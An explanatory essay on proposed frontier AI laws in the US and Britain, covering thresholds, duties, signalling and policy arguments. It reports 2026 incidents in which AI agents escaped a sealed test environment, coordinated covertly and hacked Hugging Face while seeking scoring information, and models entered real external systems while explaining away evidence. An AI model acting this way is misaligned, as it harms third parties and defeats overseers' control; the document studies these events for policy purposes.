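# Laws against catastrophic risks from frontier AI: the proposals and how governments signal them

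## What a frontier AI law would cover, and how governments announce one

A frontier AI law is a statute that puts duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent disasters those models might cause or help cause. It differs from point-of-use regulation, under which each sector's regulator (for medicines or banking, say) oversees how people use AI but not how companies build the models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and the European Union has binding duties for developers of large models. A bill is before the US Congress. British ministers promised a bill but did not introduce one.

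Governments can take years to enact a frontier AI law after first promising one, and they may never do so. Meanwhile, companies, investors and campaigners have to plan around what officials say, and some kinds of official statement are much better evidence of a coming law than others.

### Which models, and which risks

Legislators need a test for which models a law covers, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later training that modifies an existing model. It defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Compute is a convenient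 test because a developer knows the figure without first having to find out what the model can do, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

The bill defines catastrophic risk by a body count and a sum of money. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of a few ways:

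- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor does a fall in share prices. A law of this type therefore does not cover most complaints about AI, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and copyright, however serious they may be. Other bills set different figures.

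### What a law could require

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, a company's written plan for identifying severe risks and for what it will do when a model reaches set danger levels. The company picks those levels. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would set minimum requirements for the plan. The duty would bind companies mainly because another clause would require them to follow the plan they publish. Failing to follow it would be an offence, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

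Incident reporting is more demanding, because companies would have to tell the authorities about failures they might prefer to keep quiet. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists four kinds of reportable incident: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Loss of control has no minimum threshold of deaths or damage, so companies would have to report a near miss.

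An "independent audit" can check either whether a company has followed its own framework or whether that framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could easily pass the first kind, a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit every year. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, though it is unclear how anyone would calculate this.

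In pre-deployment testing, outside experts examine a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does this by agreement with developers. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes AISI as a government body set up to evaluate risks from advanced AI systems. A statute could give AISI a legal right of access to models, but testing would prevent harm only if someone had the power to act on a bad result.

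This power to block or withdraw a model lets the state overrule the company. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Members of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, have proposed last-resort powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The government rejected the idea in a comment to the BBC, reported by Mondaq (2026), saying that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not stop misuse elsewhere.

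Some proposals go further and would ban certain AI systems. The two current examples both target superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban any system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities. Because a ban on finished systems might come too late, the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could be used to build them. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, along with a moratorium on AI development until the country has safety regulations.

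### From manifesto to bill

A signal is a public statement or act, made before a government adopts a formal policy, from which others infer what it will do. Many signals are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses little by making or abandoning them. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker has no reason to mislead them. A minister has such a reason if they want both campaigners' approval for promising a law and investment from companies that dislike it. A conditional threat is a statement that the government will legislate if companies fail to meet some condition, such as letting officials test models before release. If the companies comply, no law follows, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the threat worked or the government never meant to carry it out.

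In Britain the earliest formal signal is usually a manifesto, the programme a party publishes before a general election. Brass explains in *What is the Constitutional Status of Manifesto Commitments?* that courts acknowledge these commitments as background to legislation but do not treat them as binding. A party that drops one breaks no rule and answers only to voters and rival parties. A manifesto commitment does make a bill easier to pass, because under the Salisbury convention the House of Lords should not block a measure that fulfils one. But the Institute for Government's *What is a manifesto?* records disputes over whether the convention applied to the coalition of 2010 and the minority government of 2017–19.

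Press briefings commit a government least. An official, often unnamed, tells a journalist that a bill is coming or has been delayed, and another official can deny it the same day if the story proves awkward. A minister's statement in a speech or interview is somewhat harder to abandon because it carries the minister's name and opponents can quote it. Even so, ministers change their minds and move jobs, and a successor can say that the policy is under review.

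The King's Speech is a more considered statement. It opens each session of Parliament, usually about once a year, and lists the bills that ministers intend to introduce, according to the Institute for Government's *King's Speech*. The government writes it and the monarch reads it out in a deliberately neutral tone, so the words "my Government will" don't express the King's own views. The elected House of Commons then debates the speech for several days and votes on it. Defeat would put the government's survival in doubt. A government last lost this vote in 1924, and Stanley Baldwin resigned as prime minister. But the vote is on the programme as a whole, and passing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill.

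The King's Speech does not bind the government, according to the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2023 King's speech?* (2023). Ministers can introduce a bill that the speech did not mention, as they did with the Northern Ireland Protocol Bill a few weeks after the 2022 speech. They can also announce a bill and let it lapse. The 2022 speech included a bill on conversion therapy, but the 2023 speech did not, and the subject returned as a draft bill in May 2026. On AI, the government of 2023 had set out an approach to regulation and did not intend to legislate "at this stage".

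Still, a place in the speech is a stronger signal than a line in an interview, because parliamentary time is scarce, departments compete for it, and anyone can later check the list against what ministers introduced. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) names 37 bills, three of them drafts, and none is an AI bill. The omission is informative but not conclusive, because the speech ends with the customary line that "other measures" will follow. The list also depends on who is in office. The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* noted at the time that if Keir Starmer, then prime minister, left office, a new leader's programme could differ significantly from the one the King had just read.

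In a consultation, a government sets out proposals and invites responses, sometimes alongside a white paper that states its policy. A consultation takes officials months and leaves a public record, so abandoning it wastes work and annoys the people who replied. But it does not oblige the government to legislate, and a government that wants to delay can consult again.

A draft bill moves the debate from intentions to specific wording. In Britain, the government may publish one so that a parliamentary committee can examine it before formal introduction. The American equivalent is a discussion draft, which individual members of Congress can release themselves. Obernolte and Trahan released one on 4 June 2026, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described as not yet formally introduced. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's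 *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traces to that earlier framework. Changes to a draft do not necessarily mean that it has failed. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he had backed the draft in order to get a better bill out of it, with help from researchers and civil society groups.

Even a bill binds no company until it passes, but it gives supporters and opponents a fixed text to count votes on, and its sponsors cannot drop it unnoticed. Its chances depend heavily on who introduces it. A British government with a Commons majority can normally pass its own bills, whereas a private member's bill such as Sobel's rarely becomes law without ministers' help. In Congress, most bills never get past committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the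 House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it went the day it was introduced.

### The events of 2026

Arguments about these laws changed during 2026, largely because of what happened at two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

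The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested the model, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applied to small and weakly protected systems. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model's successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, also went only to vetted users, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that US export controls applied to Mythos 5 until the government lifted them.

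In the July incident, by contrast, the models themselves did the damage. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with the usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledged that an OpenAI team had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but that the leaders of the later security response had not understood what those signs meant.

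The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have wanted information on how the test was scored more than the answers. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but the company supplied the transcripts they read, set the dates they could examine, and could redact non-public information. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

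The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law whose duties begin when a product goes on sale would not have covered it, which is one reason the FRONTIER Act's references to "internal use" matter.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing contractor had given them access. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

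On 30 July Anthropic blamed this more on operational failure than on the models' conduct. It withdrew much of that explanation in September. It then reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The Hugging Face case involved agents working together, but none of these four did. Both accounts were Anthropic's own, though by the time of the second it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

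## The argument for a statute and the main objections

Two papers set out the full case for a frontier AI law. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them employees of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for regulating models before release: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and abilities spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and a regulator with power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a similar case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and they wanted stricter rules to take effect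 automatically if AI passed certain capability milestones.

The argument needs five premises:

1. Frontier models can contribute to catastrophic harm.
2. Developers would bear only part of that harm and compete with one another on speed, so they take too little care.
3. Voluntary commitments and existing liability law do not close the gap.
4. A legislature can define the right models and duties well enough.
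5. The law's benefits exceed its costs.

A critic has to refute only one of these premises. But each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and evidence too weak to justify a ban may still justify a duty to report accidents.

### Evidence of danger

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The report says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Supporters of a statute can cite this evidence, but they can't claim that the report endorses one, because it does not recommend any particular policy, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety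 Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out.

The usual objection is that such evidence is too uncertain to legislate on, because failing to rule out a harm is far from showing that it would happen. On cyberattacks, the report's contributors lacked the data to judge whether attackers or defenders had gained more from AI, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, complains that American legislators impose remedies with little or no empirical evidence. He wants regulators to intervene only against proven risks at the frontier, and wants laws to fund data-gathering and to expire unless legislators renew them. His main examples are rules for AI companions, such as hourly reminders that the user is talking to a machine. These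 have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the same principle applies to frontier laws.

Frazier wrote in January 2026 and the safety report came out in February, both before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel discussed the break-in that September. Bengio, its co-chair, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* adds that the panel was not very reassured that people eventually stopped the attack. Around the same time, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of his government's agencies in June. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin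 a Dialogue on AI* calls this the first known attack by a rogue AI on a government agency.

Bengio chaired the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the 2024 paper calling for regulation, so he is not neutral, but nobody seriously disputes that the break-in happened. Premise 1 is now fairly well supported if it means that models have dangerous abilities and sometimes use them against their developers' wishes. Estimates of how likely this is to lead to a disaster on the scale the FRONTIER Act describes are still largely guesswork.

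Supporters reply that waiting for better evidence is also risky. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" because a premature law may entrench bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, as a partial solution. It makes companies disclose how they manage risk and lets officials check what they disclose, which produces evidence for later laws. This is a good argument for disclosure, incident reports and audits. It is a much weaker argument for licences and bans, because officials would have to judge which models are too dangerous, and they lack the evidence to do so.

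### Why companies may take too little care

The second premise is about incentives, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If the company has $50 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year, a tenth of the total. Suppose also that a precaution costing $200 million a year would remove the risk entirely. Buying it would bring society a net gain of $300 million a year but lose the shareholders at least $150 million, so a company that thinks only of its shareholders won't buy it.

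Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. The gap could be wider in practice, because the example assumes that victims always win in court. If they won only half the time, the company's expected loss would fall to $25 million. The gap narrows as a company grows, and one with $500 billion in assets could pay for the whole loss. The leading developers have become much more valuable, so limited assets are now less of a problem for a loss of a few billion dollars. They still matter in the worst cases, and a developer's market value might collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed the money.

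Competition makes this worse because a careful company loses ground to a faster one. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during the review. Anthropic may be hypocritical, or it may want everyone to slow down but fear the consequences of doing so alone.

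Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer, put the opposite view in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, which Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, reports in full. Anthropic had submitted Mythos to AISI for testing, he argued, which shows that companies already have a commercial incentive to put safety first. There is something to this. Businesses don't want to buy a model that leaks their data, and a developer whose model helps a terrorist will lose customers. Amodei says that safety practices also help Anthropic to recruit. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, those companies usually took more interest in the practice. (Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates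 say whatever they think will get them hired.)

But the reward for safety depends on who notices a failure and who is harmed by it. Customers can reward a company for protecting them, but in July the victim was an outside company, and the prototype mainly responsible was not for sale. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said in the same debate that Anthropic chose not to release Mythos to the public, but that a company more focused on profit might choose otherwise.

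The companies don't behave as if the market were enough. Amodei wants legislation and has set out five elements he considers the minimum. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company may support a law for selfish reasons, such as hoping it will burden rivals more. Even so, OpenAI's request is hard to reconcile with Lord Young's argument that commercial incentives are enough.

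### Voluntary commitments and the courts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

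According to METR, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The French developer Mistral had not. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version, which it released in August 2025.

The signatories had also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, and this went less well than publishing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety documentation for the model some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling this a breach of the Seoul commitments, but Google said it had honoured them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised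 to announce any such change and ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with those conditions, the clause lets one careless company lower the standard for others.

The commitments had some value because they let outsiders check the conduct of most leading developers against a published plan. But the companies wrote the plans, could rewrite them, and faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

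Voluntary testing has a better record. In the June debate the technology minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told peers that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. This is the best evidence against premise 3. But testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to offend it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Companies can also refuse testing. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, but did not conclude it.

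Liability law could in principle make a statute unnecessary, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But a victim usually has to show that the developer was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the harm. That will be difficult if a criminal used the model, or if nobody can reconstruct what an agent did and why. Courts also can't collect more than the company has. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in which courts would hold developers strictly liable (whether or not they had been careless) and award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Companies would then pay in advance for the risk of a disaster too large to compensate. Weil also suggested compulsory insurance. Much of this would require a statute, or judges willing to extend existing doctrine a long way.

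In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents carried out. If he wins, developers will have more reason to secure their tests, and premise 3 will look weaker for accidents that investigators can trace and a company can pay for. A win would do little about losses too large for the company to pay.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, arguing that it is powerful but will spread slowly through the economy, and that ordinary means can control it as it spreads. Their central claim about safety is that it is not a property of a model. A persuasive email written by a model, for example, could serve a marketing campaign or a phishing attack (an attempt to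 trick the reader into giving up a password), and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. A model that refused every such request would be useless. The better defences are therefore email filters, secure software and staff who know what to look for.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that more people will be able to build such models as training becomes cheaper, and that a policy of restricting access will fail once one such model escapes the restriction. Society would then have neglected its other defences. They propose resilience instead, which means making many parts of society harder to damage, whoever has the technology.

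Governments make a more practical version of this argument. Baroness Lloyd told peers that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators already understand the sectors that use it. A medicines regulator knows what an error in a dosing tool could do to a patient, and a banking regulator knows how a lending model could go wrong. A single AI regulator would have to learn both subjects and would duplicate existing work. Regulating AI at the point of use also avoids restricting harmless applications of powerful models.

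The argument for relying on sector regulators is persuasive for most uses of AI, but less so for catastrophic risk, because the worst uses don't belong to a regulated sector. A medicines regulator can withdraw a hospital's product, but it has no such control over someone building a biological weapon, who would not apply for a licence. The Bishop of Hereford made a related objection in the Lords, that sector-by-sector regulation is inadequate for systemic risks.

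The events of July are even harder to fit into the scheme, because OpenAI was testing the model and nobody was using it in the ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure, which better containment and better-defended websites would have stopped. They may well be right, but containment is the developer's job, and a rule requiring it would apply to the developer before anyone uses the model.

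The two approaches overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and Baroness Lloyd said only that *most* AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The remaining dispute is whether the state should also be able to order a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. The essay gives good reason for caution about such a power, because officials who rely on it may neglect the defences society needs when a similar model appears elsewhere.

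### Deciding which models to cover

Someone who accepts the first three premises may still doubt that legislators can write a good law. AI changes in months and legislation takes years, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. A statute that required particular tests would soon be obsolete. One that requires companies to manage severe risks and publish how they do it would last longer, because they could change their methods as the technology changes, but it would be less strict because it would let them set much of the standard.

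Legislators cannot be vague about which companies have to comply, however, and this is where the training-compute threshold comes in. Above the line, as Peter Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the idea, governments could require developers to report their training, monitor it, or potentially forbid it. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A common approximation, from a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, is

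compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. That is the line in the FRONTIER Act and in California's law. Only a rich company can afford so much computation, so the test also spares universities and most start-ups.

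The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate a given level of ability needs only a tenth as much compute after roughly 15 months. If a bill took two years to pass, a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations at the time of drafting with about 3 × 10^24, far below the line. Supporters used to answer that the newest models would keep growing and stay above it anyway. This was already doubtful in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

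Then on 4 December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure covers both pretraining and later training, according to a LessWrong forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a participant, pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest models exceeding 10^26 operations, and guessed that the Mythos models did. If so, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the most powerful systems. But it misses others that were at or near the frontier when released.

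California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames reliance on the 10^26 compute line, the Chinese news site ITHome (2026) reports. He may be right, but he also says that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

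The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations since June, and that this would probably affect his own company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A lower threshold would cover more of today's capable models, but it would start going out of date at once. On the sixfold estimate, the change would delay the problem by a little over a year.

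The law therefore needs a way to keep updating which models and developers it covers, and legislators have been reluctant to delegate that power. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but it cannot change them itself, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust one of the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis.

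A second option is to test what a model can do, which is closer to what legislators care about. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a simulation of the steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates indicates how much the model helps. A law could impose stricter duties once that difference passed a set level.

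But someone has to build a model before anyone can test it, and the July break-in happened during a test. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that the abilities it tracks are getting harder to measure. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale for AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A legal threshold of 150 points on some general index would therefore be fairly arbitrary. This matters less for a test of one specific danger, such as the biological simulation.

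A poorly chosen measure can rank models in the wrong order. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, to help set limits on development. GPT-4.5 did better on this measure than OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, but on Anthropic's index of overall ability o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to Radar Digital. A limit based on pretraining loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan instead wants a combination of measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

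The third option is to regulate the company, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ball has since joined OpenAI. Duties would apply to any firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, and the paper suggested $1 billion a year as one possible figure. Banking law works similarly, in that supervisors examine a bank as a whole rather than license each loan. Much of the danger in AI comes from how a company runs itself: whether it guards its models against theft, how it contains its experiments, and what it lets unreleased systems do. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's prototype in July regardless of how much compute had gone into it.

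A spending test is also imperfect, because it would catch a company that spends heavily on self-driving cars and miss a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model cheaply. In its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require another law. Drafters can avoid catching some companies of the first kind by combining tests. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and staff numbers alongside training compute, and adds a requirement about what the systems can do.

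Premise 4 therefore holds, but in a weaker form than early supporters hoped. Compute alone no longer identifies the right models. A company-level test, combined with a compute or capability test that officials can update, would work better for the few large developers that matter most at present. If training costs keep falling, small laboratories will be the hard case, and nobody has a good rule for them yet.

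### Weighing costs against benefits

Whether the last premise holds depends heavily on which duty the law imposes. Opponents warn that such laws could burden start-ups and developers who publish their models' weights, lead foreign companies to withhold models from countries with strict rules, create conflicting rules in different US states, and let large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They also fear that the US would lose ground to China, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink America's lead less than many people assume.

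Much depends on which duties the law imposes. The hypothetical developer from earlier has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion loss. If a law requiring a safety framework, incident reports and an annual audit cut that chance by a tenth, it would save an expected $50 million a year, and a large company could probably comply for less.

Suppose instead that officials delayed a model for three months, and that the model was worth $1 billion a month to its users and the company. The delay would cost $3 billion and save only $500 million, even if it removed a whole year's risk. If the chance of the same loss were 1 in 100, the delay would save $5 billion and be worthwhile.

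Nobody knows which of those probabilities is closer to the truth for any real model. Reporting and audit duties make sense across a wide range of estimates, provided they reduce the risk a little. Powers to delay or withdraw a model are worth using only if the danger is at the higher end, so the case for them depends on officials being able to recognise a model that dangerous.

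## Britain from 2024 to May 2026: a promised bill that was not introduced

Labour first promised a frontier AI law while in opposition. In November 2023, during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" of the small group of companies building the most powerful models. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) lists three duties he proposed for these companies: reporting any plan to train a model beyond certain capabilities, testing their models under independent oversight, and meeting tough information security standards. By February 2024 Kyle was describing a narrower plan, a statutory code requiring companies to share test data with the government, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

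Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised to make AI safe by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise took up half a sentence in the chapter on growth, which the party's *Kickstart economic growth* reproduces; the other half was about sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour did not specify any duty, regulator or date. But by limiting the regulation to a "handful" of companies, it signalled to almost every British business that the law would not apply to it. In the same chapter, Labour promised to clear planning barriers for new data centres. The party evidently thought it could regulate the leading developers and attract AI investment at the same time.

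Labour won the election on 4 July, and Kyle became technology secretary. Euronews (2024) reported that many people expected an AI bill in the King's Speech on 17 July. Instead the King said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. This was weaker than the manifesto, because ministers were now promising only to try, and "binding regulation" had become "requirements". The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) also names a bill in square brackets after most of the measures it announces, but not after this one. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* counts 40 bills in the speech, so the government was planning plenty of legislation on other subjects.

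The briefing notes published with the speech did not describe the planned law, so lawyers had little other information about it. Osborne Clarke inferred in *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* that the legislation either needed more work or faced disagreements that would require another consultation. The firm found this surprising because Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had been drafting AI legislation for some time.

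### Kyle's short bill

Kyle gave the clearest account of the bill at a *Financial Times* conference on 6 November 2024, the day after the US presidential election. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed a year earlier to let governments test their models before release. Kyle called the arrangement "a good code" and said it was "working", according to the newspaper's report as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would make the testing agreements legally binding and move the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, out of his department to become an independent arm's-length body.

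The government never published a draft. Even the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with close links to Labour, relied on press reports when it described the bill's two aims in *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. Nobody outside government therefore knows how the bill would have identified the models it covered, what penalty a company would have faced for refusing a test, or whether AISI could have delayed a release after a bad result.

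Kyle sought to reassure technology companies. Computing reported that he told them he would not let the measure become a "Christmas tree bill", one on which legislators hang unrelated proposals. On 3 December he told the House of Commons science committee that companies would not face stricter conditions once their voluntary testing became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*). On that description, the bill would have changed very little for companies that were already cooperating. Its value lay in stopping them from withdrawing later, or in reaching developers that had never agreed to take part.

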